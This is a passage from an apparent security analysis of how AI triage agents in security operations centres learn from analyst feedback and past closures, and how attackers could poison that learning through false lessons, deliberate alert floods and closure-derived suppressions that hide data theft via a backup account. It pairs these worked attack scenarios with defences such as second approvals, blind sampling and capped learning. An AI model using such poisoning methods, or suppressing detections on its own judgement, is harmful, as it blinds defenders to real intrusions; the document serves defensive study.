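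The conflict check can also protect a false lesson that was submitted first. An analyst who later submits a correction gets an error message identifying the earlier feedback, so the analyst can at least find it. Microsoft suggests either rejecting the earlier feedback or rewriting the new feedback so that the two no longer conflict. Rewriting is easier for most analysts, because only a Security Administrator can reject feedback, but it leaves the false lesson in use.

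An analyst can teach the agent with only the permissions the agent itself uses. For email, these are read access to Security Copilot, basic security data, and the content and metadata of emails, plus permission to manage alerts. An analyst who handles reported phishing probably has them all. Microsoft's earlier documentation for the phishing agent lists one set of permissions for both viewing its results and teaching it, so a team can't use these permissions to let an analyst see the results but not teach the agent. If the team runs the agent under an ordinary user account, which Microsoft allows, an intruder who steals that account gets the permissions too.

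The same analyst can write the reason, approve the preview and save the lesson, so one stolen account is enough to add a false lesson. A colleague who notices it has to ask an administrator to remove it. This restriction is reasonable, because an intruder could otherwise remove lessons that identify real phishing. But it would be better to let any analyst suspend a lesson that makes the agent more lenient until an administrator decides whether to keep it. The agent would then go back to judging the affected emails without the lesson. Removing a lesson that makes the agent stricter would still require an administrator.

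These steps seem to have stayed the same since May. Microsoft's June 2026 training page describes the same process, and Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of product announcements, lists no changes to it between July and November.

In June, Microsoft replaced the agent's access to all emails with access only to emails associated with alerts. Microsoft describes the narrower permission as a way to let analysts preview or download those emails without giving them access to everyone's mail. The change makes the agent safer to run, but if teaching it still requires only the agent's own permissions, people with narrower access can now teach it too.

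### How Elastic's agents read past closures

In November 2026, Elastic, a search and security software company, described the agents in its own SOC. They learn from ordinary case closures, without anybody saving a lesson. When a detection rule fires, software collects the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the previous 30 days, along with the analyst's closure reason and summary, the comments, and the verdict and confidence that the agents gave at the time.

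Three agents then work in sequence. The Pattern Finder compares the old cases with the new alert and reports what percentage of recent cases were false positives or benign, whether the activity is rare or common, and how severe the alert seems. The investigation agent combines this report with a guide written by the engineers who created the rule, searches the telemetry and reaches a verdict. The last agent writes a summary for the analyst.

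Under the Pattern Finder's prompt, the analyst's closure reason "should be seen as the truth", and so should the analyst's summary. This is a reasonable way to correct an agent that is often wrong, but it gives the agent no basis for questioning a closure made from a stolen account or by a deceived analyst.

Chen and colleagues, whose agent also learns from analysts' decisions, are more cautious. They treat those decisions as reflecting one company's boundaries and risk tolerance, not as universal truth. After deployment, their design calls for checking a sample of the alerts that the agent closed by itself. If a check finds a missed threat, the system must relearn its triage instructions from recent cases. These checks can catch a false belief that the closures alone would keep confirming, if the person checking investigates each alert afresh.

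Suppose the only recent cases on a rule are three false benign closures on svc-backup. The Pattern Finder would report that every recent case was harmless. The investigation agent could still reach the right verdict, because Elastic tells it to follow the engineers' guide first. If the guide requires checking the destination against the company's own backup servers, that check would expose the transfer. But the agent might miss it if the guide only requires looking for unusual behaviour, because the false closures have made the behaviour look usual.

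Elastic gave the Pattern Finder no tools and argues that injected text therefore can't override its behaviour. A false statement in a case comment can still change the report that the investigation agent reads next. The comments also include the agents' earlier summaries and any mistakes in them.

### Accuracy or deference

Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts went from about 60% correct to 92%, counting a verdict as correct when it matches the analyst's closure reason. Before this improvement, Elastic gave the agents past closures, the engineers' guides, and personnel data, such as who had recently joined or was about to leave. Because the improvement followed all of these changes, it is unknown how much came from the closures.

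When the agents were right about 60% of the time, analysts had stopped reading their summaries, so most closures were probably independent judgements. As accuracy improved, analysts began to check the summary and close the case straight away. Elastic then added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it. Disagreeing takes more effort than pressing the button, so some of the agreement may come from analysts accepting the verdict without judging the case independently.

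A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of cases in which the agent is right, and d the share in which analysts accept its verdict without checking. Suppose that analysts are always right when they do check. The measured agreement is then:

agreement = d + (1 − d)a

If analysts check every case, 92% agreement means that the agent is right 92% of the time. If they accept half the verdicts unchecked, it is right only 84% of the time. If they accept 80% unchecked, it is right only 60% of the time, because 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92. That much deference seems unlikely at Elastic, where analysts had recently ignored the summaries because they were unreliable, and the added context probably did help. But we can't tell from the published figure how much of the agreement reflects accuracy and how much reflects deference. It is also unclear how much of the 92% Elastic measured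 after it introduced the button.

When an analyst defers to a wrong verdict and accepts it in one click, the agents treat that closure as the truth for the next 30 days. If the button's automatic notes go into the summary field, the agents will also read them as the analyst's own explanation. The wrong verdict then supports the same verdict on the next alert, and measured accuracy goes up each time an analyst accepts it.

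A high accuracy score can hide missed attacks even without deference. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that dismissed all 50 alerts would be right 96% of the time but miss both real threats. In one of Chen and colleagues' test sets, only 5 of 150 alerts were threats, so dismissing everything would score about 97%. They therefore also report recall, the share of threats that the agent escalates. Recall doesn't account for false closures, because it leaves out any threat that an analyst labelled as harmless.

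The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed expected that, as staff delegate more to language models, they would worry less about false positives and more about attacks that get through because staff rely too heavily on the models.

A team can measure how often analysts defer to the agent by hiding its verdict on a random sample of cases until the analyst has recorded a decision. If the agent and analyst agree in 170 of 200 such cases, the true agreement rate is probably between about 80% and 90%. A much higher rate on cases where analysts see the verdict first would suggest that they often defer. Real attacks will be scarce in a random sample, so the team should add some from past incidents and red team exercises. The blind decisions are also the best closures for the agent to learn from, since its own verdict hasn't influenced them.

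### How much one correction changes

Stellar Cyber ran an internal test of whether its agent follows corrections. Several AI models judged each of 150 real alerts without seeing the product's verdict, and the team anchored their judgements with a human expert's labels to get a reference verdict for each alert. Where the product's original verdict differed from the reference, the team stored a correction in memory. It then reran triage on those alerts with and without the memory. Matches with the reference rose from about 13% without the memory to about 52% with it.

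This is a vendor's test of its own product, and Stellar Cyber doesn't say how many of the 150 alerts it corrected. It cautions that the figures come from a controlled set and don't guarantee performance in production. The test also seems to have reused the alerts that produced the corrections, which are easier to recognise than new alerts of the same kind. Even so, nearly half the verdicts didn't match. This may be because the agent weighs a correction against other evidence instead of applying it as a fixed rule.

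Stellar Cyber selected these alerts because the original verdict had been wrong, so an unchanged agent that always gave the same answer would have scored zero, not 13%. Some verdicts probably changed only because a language model's answers vary. The effect of the memory is the difference between the two runs, about 39 percentage points.

The test is still reasonable evidence that one stored correction often changes a later verdict. Stellar Cyber didn't test false corrections, and the result doesn't directly apply to them. The true corrections agreed with the facts of the alert, whereas a false one may have to overcome evidence against it. An agent that can see malware on a host might ignore a note that the host is safe. In the svc-backup case, though, the telemetry can't contradict the note, so a false correction might work about as well as a true one.

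A team can measure how often false corrections stop its agent from escalating alerts by testing an isolated copy of the agent. It selects alerts that the agent should escalate, stores a false correction for each, and compares repeated runs with and without the corrections. If the agent escalates 45 of 50 alerts without them and 27 with them, the false corrections have suppressed 18 of the 45 escalations, or 40%. The team should also include similar alerts for which it stored no correction, because a false correction about one backup account may affect how the agent handles alerts about others.

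### Mass false feedback against Gmail

Attackers were giving false feedback to security systems long before language models. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" to shift the boundary its filter had learned between spam and legitimate mail. Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them moved the boundary.

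Bursztein recommends three defences against this kind of attack. The first is to limit how much any small group of users or addresses can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. The second is to run the new version of the filter beside the old one on the same traffic and compare the results. The third is to keep a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release. Bursztein adds that a user report should never lead directly to a penalty against a person. The operator should first assess whether the report is authentic and combine it with other signals.

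The first defence works less well in a SOC. Gmail has so many users that attackers needed large numbers of reports to influence it. In a SOC, five analysts may supply all of an agent's feedback, and one bad lesson can be enough to mislead it. Limiting each analyst's share of the feedback would mostly restrict the people who know the systems best. The other two defences work well in a SOC. Before a new lesson takes effect, the team can run the agent with and without it on last week's alerts and on a fixed set of known attacks. If the lesson about svc-backup causes the agent to dismiss a known case of data theft by a backup account, the team should reject or narrow the lesson.

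The fixed test set has to be inaccessible to the agent, and its labels shouldn't come from the closures under test. Otherwise, a false belief could enter both the memory and the test meant to detect it. Passing the test doesn't prove that a lesson is true, because a false lesson about a single new domain may not affect any of the known attacks. Someone still has to check the lesson itself.

### A checklist for accepting feedback

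Teams should decide separately who may teach the agent, which lessons need a second person's approval and which feedback the agent should never learn from. The checks should be strictest for feedback that leads the agent to dismiss more alerts. Feedback that makes it escalate more can usually take effect without a second approval, as long as the agent can't block accounts or servers by itself. Some software, such as Microsoft's, lets one analyst save a lesson alone, so the team may have to enforce the second approval itself. An administrator can do this by reading the feedback page every day and rejecting any lesson that needed a second approval but didn't get it.

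**Who may teach**

- Analysts may teach from cases they investigated themselves.
- Nobody may teach the agent about their own account, mailbox or computer.
- The agent's own account may not submit feedback.
- Each lesson must state the accounts, hosts or addresses it covers, and must go no further than what the analyst checked.

**What needs a second person**

- Any lesson that would lead the agent to dismiss alerts.
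- Any lesson that names an outside domain or address as trusted.
- Any change that removes or weakens a lesson about a known threat.
- Any feedback from an account with a recent suspicious sign-in or password reset.

The second person should confirm the reason using a source outside the case. If they need to ask the account's owner, they should use contact details already on file.

**What to record without learning from it**

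- Bare clicks and closure codes, including one-click acceptance of the agent's verdict. This also keeps them out of training data, since attackers can use feedback to plant false knowledge in a model for all its users, the subject of *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).
- Closures that the agent made by itself.
- Reports and comments from the users who started the case. There is a precedent in Microsoft's Purview, where a separate agent triages alerts about insider risk: Microsoft said when it released that agent that it receives users' feedback itself and doesn't use it for the agent's memory.
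- Reasons that rest only on text an outsider could have written.
- Closures that analysts made in a hurry while clearing a backlog.

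## Keeping alert floods from producing false benign closures

Analysts clearing a backlog give the agent poor feedback, and an attacker can create the backlog. In an alert flood, the attacker repeats a harmless action that matches a detection rule. Analysts or the agent examine the first few alerts, find nothing wrong and close the rest quickly. The agent then learns from these closures that this type of alert is noise. When the attacker later does something harmful that matches the same rule, the agent is more likely to dismiss it.

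Suppose the rule that fires on svc-backup covers large night-time transfers from any account. The intruder also controls an employee's laptop and uses it to upload public video files to a well-known storage service 150 times in a few days. Each upload is harmless but triggers the rule. The intruder starts copying company data through svc-backup only after these uploads.

The flood takes up analysts' time, so they make more mistakes on everything in the queue. It also adds 150 benign closures to the rule's record, which make the rule look noisier even if they are all correct.

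### How hurry leads to wrong closures

Three analysts working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes a day between them. With 144 alerts, they can spend 10 minutes on each. If a flood raises the total to 400, they can either spend 3.6 minutes on each or keep to 10 minutes and leave 256 unopened.

In 3.6 minutes, an analyst can look up a transfer's destination and compare the alert with recent ones, which are all harmless because of the flood. Finding the change request for svc-backup or reaching the account's owner usually takes longer, so the analyst is most likely to skip the check that would expose the intruder. The same three people handle alerts from other rules, so they are likely to skip the slower checks on those too.

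Over time, such overload leads to alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, defines this as a state in which at least one of three quantities exceeds what the SOC can tolerate: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift.

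None of these measures reveals false benign closures well. Mislabelling harmless alerts as malicious is the opposite error, and a high accuracy score can hide attacks that analysts miss, just as it can for agents. As evidence that accuracy falls, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports, not counts of wrong closures, so it is unclear how many more mistakes analysts make at 3.6 minutes than at 10.

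A recent exercise does show the kind of mistake to expect. In August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the results of simultaneous red team attacks on two organisations, which ComplianceHub (2026) places in the government and water sectors. Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* reports that the government-sector SOC was receiving thousands of false positives, many rated more severe than the alerts from the intrusion. Its staff eventually reviewed alerts that the red team had triggered on SCCM, Microsoft's software for managing a company's computers, but they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it was for, and marked the activity as a false positive. An agent that learned from this closure would have become more likely to dismiss the next such alert.

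Antipov (2026) recounts in the Russian news report *Поздравляем, ваш SOC ослеп* that the first malicious files at the water-sector organisation triggered only medium-severity alerts, but the SOC isolated the three infected computers within minutes. At the government-sector organisation, poor coordination between teams helped to hide the intrusion, as did noise.

### How correct closures change the odds

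Suppose the transfer rule has 50 closures, 40 benign and 10 malicious. Before the agent looks at the details of a new alert, the odds that it is malicious are 10 to 40, or a 20% chance. The agent then finds evidence, such as a destination the company has never used, that is six times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity. Multiplying the odds by six gives 60 to 40, or a 60% chance.

After the 150 uploads, the record holds 190 benign closures and 10 malicious ones. The same evidence now gives odds of 60 to 190, or a 24% chance that the transfer is malicious. An agent that escalates anything above 50% would have escalated svc-backup's transfer before the flood but would dismiss it afterwards. To get back to 60%, it would need evidence 28.5 times as likely in an attack as in benign activity.

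The arithmetic is sound, and during the flood a random alert from this rule is more likely to be harmless. After the uploads stop, new alerts come from the same mixture of activity as before the flood, but the closures remain in the record and make those alerts look safer than they are. In Elastic's SOC, that record covers 30 days.

The fall to 24% also depends on how the agent uses the record. Suppose the factor of six comes from 6 of the 10 malicious alerts and 4 of the 40 benign ones having involved a new destination. An agent could compare svc-backup's transfer only with past alerts that also involved a new destination. If none of the 150 uploads did, it would still find 6 malicious alerts and 4 benign ones, and the chance that the transfer is malicious would stay at 60%. If 15 did, it would find 6 and 19, which gives 24%. If all did, it would find 6 and 154, which gives about 4%.

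A crude flood therefore mainly misleads an agent that relies on the rule's overall false positive rate, the kind of percentage that Elastic's Pattern Finder reports. Comparing an alert only with similar past alerts protects against a crude flood, but not against an attacker who makes the harmless alerts closely resemble the planned attack. It also leaves the agent fewer past cases to learn from, here 10 instead of 50.

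For a busier rule with 5,000 closures in the same proportions, 150 more benign ones would lower the chance only from 60% to about 59%.

### How much noise SOCs already have

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-member SOC. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all alerts were associated with successful attacks. If all nine members had spent eight hours a day only reading alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert on the quietest days and 2 seconds on the busiest. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the addresses involved.

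When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate agent escalates mostly false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how detection rules accumulate exceptions, credits this argument to the researcher Axelsson. If 10 of 100,000 alerts were real attacks, an agent that caught all 10 and wrongly escalated 1% of the rest would escalate about 1,010 alerts, and only about 1% of those would be real. Teams therefore have a strong reason to let an agent learn which alerts are harmless, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the agent with alerts.

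At least 27% of the centre's alerts came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate business explanation. Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, a study of 21 practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A benign closure therefore usually means that the activity was acceptable in that case, and seldom that the rule is faulty or that the same activity would be acceptable from another account.

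Failed attacks need more care, because anyone on the internet can produce them in large numbers. If analysts close them as benign because they did no damage, each attempt makes the rule's record look more harmless. If analysts close them as malicious, a flood makes the agent escalate more of the rule's alerts and adds to the backlog. A separate closure code for failed attempts avoids both problems, as long as the agent leaves these cases out when it calculates the odds of a successful attack.

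Ordinary changes in a company can have the same effect as a flood. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from its contributors' own customers. Some 73,000 of these came from employees' use of AI tools, and this group grew by 685% between February and June 2026. The contributors classed 94.1% of the group as noise and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. Coding agents routinely read stored credentials and open network tunnels, which intruders also do. A rule that watches for either could produce hundreds of alerts that are correctly closed as benign in a few weeks, and a learning agent would then be slower to suspect real credential theft.

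### Whether attackers flood on purpose

Attackers once had ready-made tools for creating alert floods. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) describes two from around 2001, Stick and Snot. Both read the detection rules of Snort, a free intrusion detection system, and sent traffic designed to match them. The resulting mass of false alerts could hide a real attack from the analyst. A later version of Snort made these floods harder to create by requiring at least three packets for an alert where one had been enough.

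Later work consists mostly of models. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) points out that flooding a network from outside reveals an address that administrators can easily block. Flooding from a machine the attacker already controls works better, and the attacker can repeat earlier steps of the intrusion to hide how far it has progressed.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) modelled attackers who use feints to exhaust the operators of industrial plants. In its example, repeated failed logins to a database distract the operators while the attacker slowly changes the temperature of a nuclear reactor. In simulations, the most destructive floods left the attacker worse off overall. That result is less reassuring for an agent that learns from closures, because 150 alerts spread over a few days might change a rule's record without exhausting anybody.

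There seems to be no well-documented recent case of an attacker flooding a SOC with alerts, either to tire its analysts or to change what an agent learns. The nearest observed behaviour is the mass false feedback against Gmail's spam filter. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because SOCs rarely publish internal data and a successful flood would look like an ordinary noisy rule. But attackers may also have little need to create a flood. In CISA's exercise, the red team benefited from existing noise.

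Deliberate flooding is therefore plausible but unproven. The protections are still worth having because a new backup product or coding tool can distort the record just as badly.

### Why tireless agents are still at risk

Software doesn't get tired, so an agent can mostly examine the 400th alert of the day as carefully as the first. A flood is therefore unlikely to cause hurried mistakes, which is a good reason to let agents handle floods.

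But careful investigation costs money. The agents in *CORTEX* took a median of 152 seconds per alert and used 23,600 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Investigating 400 alerts would use 9.4 million tokens and take about 17 hours one after another, or much less if many copies ran in parallel. A team with a fixed budget might switch to a cheaper agent during a flood and make more mistakes, much as people do when they are short of time. The single agent with tools that served as a comparison in the same paper used 4,152 tokens per alert, but its F1 score for identifying alerts that needed action, which penalises both missed alerts and false alarms, was 0.66 against 0.78.

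Even an agent with unlimited resources works from the skewed record, because it reads closures that hurried analysts made and may add its own. If it correctly closes 150 harmless uploads in an hour and learns from them, the odds become 10 to 190 by the end of that hour. Analysts notice when their queue nearly triples, but an agent may clear the same flood before anyone sees a backlog.

CORTEX avoids the problem because its designers switched off all memory between alerts. That protects the agent from a skewed record but also stops it learning anything true from earlier alerts. Few researchers have looked for a middle way. Ndichu and colleagues found that tests against attackers who adapt to the defence were rare. They call for an auditable way to turn closures into rule changes without creating "attacker-controlled blind spots".

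### Limiting what a flood can teach

The most direct protection is to count a burst of alerts from one source as a single alert. If the same laptop triggers the same rule 150 times in a few days and every closure is benign, the record gains only one benign closure. The agent still investigates each alert.

| Closures in the record | Benign | Malicious | Chance of an attack, given the same evidence |
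|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| All 150 uploads counted | 190 | 10 | 24% |
| One laptop, counted once | 41 | 10 | 59% |
| 15 laptops, each counted once | 55 | 10 | 52% |

As the last row shows, an attacker can get around the limit by using more machines. The software therefore has to identify the source from fields that the attacker can't write, such as the authenticated account or the device's registered identity. The limit also means the agent will take longer to learn that repeated legitimate activity from one source is normal, such as a build server that triggers a rule every hour.

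Bursts of malicious alerts should not be counted alert by alert either. In November 2021, an attacker took over a database server at the supercomputing centre and used it to try to log in to outside machines. Yang and colleagues traced 1,069 alerts of a single type to those attempts. Counting each alert separately would have made the rule that raised them look far more reliable than it was. Software also should not treat repetition as a sign that alerts are harmless. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 596 alerts, some of which recurred for more than seven days. The paper interprets this persistence as a strong sign that defenders had misidentified the attacker's way in or failed to contain the attack.

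Limiting the alerts themselves is riskier than limiting how many benign closures the agent records. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposed a token bucket, a standard way of capping a rate. Each alert uses one token, new tokens arrive at a fixed pace, and the system holds back alerts when no tokens are left. The paper combined this with software that links related alerts, to reduce the chance of losing an important one. A learning agent can instead apply the token bucket only to its record of benign closures. For example, each rule could add at most five a day, however many alerts analysts close.

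A team should also stop the agent from learning from benign closures made during a flood until someone has reviewed them. This hold has to cover every rule the hurried analysts worked on, not just the one that flooded, because a mistake about svc-backup may come from a different queue on the same day. Closures that confirm an attack can go into the record straight away. The drawback is that the agent keeps escalating harmless activity it could have learned about, when analysts are already busy. An attacker could start floods to stop the agent from learning, but that would make the agent less useful without teaching it to ignore attacks.

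Analysts can review a sample of the closures once the flood is over. If 10% of the closures are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one error about 96% of the time. Reviewing those 30 cases at 10 minutes each takes five hours, roughly a fifth of the three analysts' combined working day. But if there is only one real attack among 150 closures, a random sample of 30 has just a 20% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore also pick out closures that differ from the rest of the flood, such as the only one involving a different account or destination. Yang and colleagues found that rare alert patterns can help isolate real attacks.

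Analysts need a truthful way to close cases they can't resolve in time. *CORTEX* has an "undetermined" category for alerts with too little evidence, and the SCCM alerts in CISA's exercise would have belonged there. The agent should not count these closures as either benign or malicious. Some analysts will use the category to empty their queue, so the team has to assign someone to reopen these cases.

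All of this depends on noticing the flood, and counting each rule's closures daily is usually enough. A rule with 50 closures in 30 days averages fewer than two a day, so the team could set a warning at seven a day. An attacker who spread 150 uploads evenly over a month would raise the average to nearly seven and soon trigger the warning. An attacker who added only two a day would trigger it occasionally at most, but would still add 60 closures in a month, lowering the chance in the example to 37.5% instead of 24%. A second limit on the monthly total would catch this slower attack. With hundreds of rules, chance or new software will cause some warnings, and each takes an analyst a few minutes to explain.

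A warning should lead to a review, not automatic retraining. Ndichu and colleagues describe drift detectors, which monitor a model's predictions and trigger retraining when the pattern changes. During a flood, retraining would teach the model from closures that the team needs to keep out of the training data.

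## Reviewing suppressions and exclusions derived from past closures

A team flooded with harmless alerts may silence them instead of retraining the model. Some products help by creating suppressions or exclusions based on how analysts closed past cases. If those closures were wrong, or an attacker triggered the alerts behind them, the new rule protects the attacker.

Such a rule can look ordinary. WitFoo's *Filter Rules*, a list of ready-made noise filters, has one for backup transfers and another for logins by service accounts. An intruder using svc-backup would produce both kinds of activity.

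### How closures become rules

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, suggests exclusions but leaves the decision to a person. When an engineer edits a detection rule, Sentinel can list accounts, addresses and other entities strongly associated with incidents the team closed as false positives. The engineer clicks a plus sign to exclude one from the rule's query. Microsoft labels the feature a preview and says machine learning models produce the suggestions.

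A suggested exclusion may rest on only a few closures. *Detection tuning* (romarsia, 2021) describes a port-scanning rule that raised seven incidents in 14 days. Analysts closed five as true positives and two as false positives, and Sentinel suggested excluding the address behind the two false positives. The exclusion made sense only because the company used that address for scanning. The analysts knew this, but two closures were not enough to establish it.

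Red Canary, which monitors other companies' systems for attacks, lets customers describe in plain language what they don't want to hear about. An AI system, the Threat Review Agent, applies these instructions to new alerts. According to Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026), customers can write the instructions themselves, or the software can infer them from comments customers left when closing cases as authorised activity. An administrator has to activate an inferred instruction before it takes effect.

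The administrator needs to compare the suggested instruction with the customer's comment. In Red Canary's example, the customer comments that staff may use Zoom from personal devices, even over a VPN, and that conditional access (a policy check on each sign-in) allowed this sign-in. The suggested instruction suppresses Zoom sign-ins from unmanaged devices and unknown VPNs but leaves out the policy check. If an administrator approved it as written, it would also suppress sign-ins that never passed the check.

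According to Red Canary's *Customizations*, the agent treats an alert as a threat unless an instruction justifies suppressing it, the agent can't suppress alerts classed as malicious software, and Red Canary may override an instruction when it has high confidence that a threat is real. But customers can also create a rule without writing an instruction. When they close a case as authorised, they can tick a box to say they would prefer not to see such threats again. Red Canary's *Understanding the I would prefer not to see threats in the future* explains that the tick automatically creates an exclusion for low-severity unwanted software, but only records a preference for everything else.

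LimaCharlie, a security platform that AI agents can operate, allows the most automation. *Agentic AI Security* (Ballmer, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a single prompt led an agent to find the three noisiest detection rules, judge whether their alerts were benign, write a false positive rule for each, and apply and test all three. The test showed that the suppressions worked, but not whether they would also hide real attacks.

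The prompt told the agent to act only if it had high confidence. Ballmer's *Detection Engineering with LimaCharlie and Claude Code* (2026) recommends keeping that condition so that uncertain cases go to a person. However, the model judges its own confidence, and a poisoned memory could raise it. According to LimaCharlie, Claude Code requests approval for each action, so teams don't have to rely on the model's confidence.

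Sentinel gives people the most control, followed by Red Canary and then LimaCharlie. In Sentinel, a person decides on each exclusion. At Red Canary, a person approves an instruction once, and an agent then interprets it for every new alert. In LimaCharlie's demonstration, a person only wrote the prompt.

Letting an agent choose the noisiest rules also lets attackers influence the choice. The 150 video uploads in the flood example could push the transfer rule into the top three. Another of Ballmer's posts, *Agentic AI Security* (April 2026), describes a design by security researcher David Burkett in which an agent can disable a new detection rule entirely if the rule floods the queue. Anyone who can trigger such a rule often enough could switch it off.

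### Why a silenced alert is worse than a wrong verdict

An agent with a false belief about svc-backup still receives an alert every night. If it wrongly dismisses nine out of ten, it escalates about three a month, and an analyst who investigates one of them can correct the belief. An exclusion for svc-backup stops these alerts from reaching the agent. Nobody then makes a new closure, so nothing in the rule's record ever contradicts the old ones.

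*The Exclusion Ratchet* suggests that maintainers seldom withdraw exclusions because people review a detection rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing on the activity that someone should reconsider. The rule still fires on other activity, so it appears to be working. The paper presents this explanation as consistent with its data, not as a measured result.

The usual statistics make the problem harder to see, because after the exclusion the transfer rule produces fewer false positives and the team has less work, whether or not the hidden transfers were harmless. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, part of a guide to using AI in detection work, warns against "tuning to silence", which means narrowing a rule until it fires for almost nothing.

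### What remains on record

A team can discover the mistake more easily if the rule preserves the alerts it matches. A suppression may hide an alert but keep the record, so a reviewer can still open it. An exclusion prevents the alert from being created, so the reviewer has to search the telemetry, which the company may have deleted by then. Products use these terms differently, so checking what happens to a matching alert is safer than relying on the feature's name.

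| Method | What happens to a matching alert | Where a reviewer can look |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in a Sentinel query | The rule never creates it | Telemetry only |
| Sentinel automation rule | Sentinel creates an incident and closes it at once | Closed incidents, with the reason and any comment |
| Red Canary instruction | The agent keeps it out of notifications and reports | A list of suppressed threats, with explanations |
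| LimaCharlie false positive rule | The platform filters it out after the detection rule matches | Telemetry, by running the detection rule again |
| Elastic exception | Elastic never writes it | Telemetry only |
| Elastic alert suppression | Elastic groups repeats into the first alert | The first alert |
| Elastic snooze | Elastic stores it but sends no notification | The normal list of alerts |

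Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* advises teams to reserve exceptions for activity that is definitely never relevant, and to use suppression when they need at least one alert as evidence. But suppression groups repeated alerts, and if Elastic groups them by account alone, a transfer by svc-backup to the attacker's address could be hidden in an alert about a genuine backup an hour earlier.

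The record helps only if somebody reviews it. Red Canary's *Manage Suppressed Threats*, which now calls the service Zscaler MDR, explains how to set up a notification for each suppressed threat. It also says a suppressed threat stays out of reports and statistics even after someone reopens it. A team that wants to know how often the agent wrongly suppressed a threat therefore has to keep its own count.

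### How little 48 benign closures prove

Suppose analysts have closed 48 alerts about svc-backup's nightly transfers, all as benign, and an agent proposes an exclusion. Let p be the true share of such alerts that are malicious. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no malicious case among 48 is (1 − p)⁴⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence:

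p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 6.05%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For more than about 30 cases, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer. Here that is 3/48, or 6.25%.

At 48 alerts a month, a 6% rate would mean about three malicious transfers a month, all hidden by the exclusion. The true rate is probably far lower, since 6% is an upper limit and not an estimate, but 48 closures are too few to establish that. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 closures, all benign, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. For the two false positives in romarsia's example, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78%.

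The calculation also assumes that analysts would have recognised a malicious transfer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly says that readers of drug trials should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. If analysts recognise only half of all malicious transfers, the limit for svc-backup doubles to about 12%. The cases may not be independent either, because 48 runs of one scheduled job are more like one observation repeated 48 times.

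The limit is not valid if the attacker produced the sample. The formula applies only when past and future alerts come from the same mixture of activity, and an intruder who controls svc-backup can change that mixture at will. They could send harmless files to a new address for 48 nights, wait for the exclusion, and then send company data. Leaving out suspicious closures helps only if the team can identify them. If 40 of the 48 transfers went to an address nobody can vouch for, the remaining eight give a limit of 31%.

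A run of benign closures is therefore a good reason to consider a rule, but approving one should rest on much stronger evidence, such as proof that the company owns the destination.

### Tracing the closures and narrowing the rule

The reviewer should start with the closures behind the proposal, checking who closed each case, when, and on what evidence. The reviewer sets aside closures that the agent made by itself or that analysts made with one click or during a flood of alerts. If only three of the 48 remain, only those three support the proposal. The reviewer then confirms the reason from a source outside the cases, as for a lesson.

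The reviewer should preferably do this before seeing the agent's opinion. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint. The same effect may occur when a person approves an exclusion already labelled as benign.

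The next step is to narrow the rule so that an exclusion for svc-backup applies only when the account, host, process and destination all match. An intruder who uses the account from another machine, or sends data to another address, would then set off an alert. But narrowing doesn't make a poisoned rule safe. A rule limited to svc-backup, its usual server, the genuine backup program and the attacker's address would still hide the theft. A reviewer would find the problem only by checking who owns the destination.

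The process condition is often the weakest of the four. *The Exclusion Ratchet* analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. An attacker without special privileges could match 64.1% of the 5,336 file paths and names in the exclusions by choosing a suitable filename. Another 33.0% named protected system locations, where an attacker would need higher privileges to write a file.

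Vendors' own examples have this weakness. Red Canary suggests an instruction to suppress any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", which is a testing tool in the example. An attacker could give malware the same name to have it suppressed. Red Canary's engineers used to be stricter. *Suppressors 101* required at least the program's MD5 hash (a fingerprint of its contents) and the detector that had raised the event. One example in LimaCharlie's *False Positive Rules* ignores a filename in any folder, and another ignores every detection from a host. LimaCharlie's false positive rules also apply across all detection rules unless the author restricts them.

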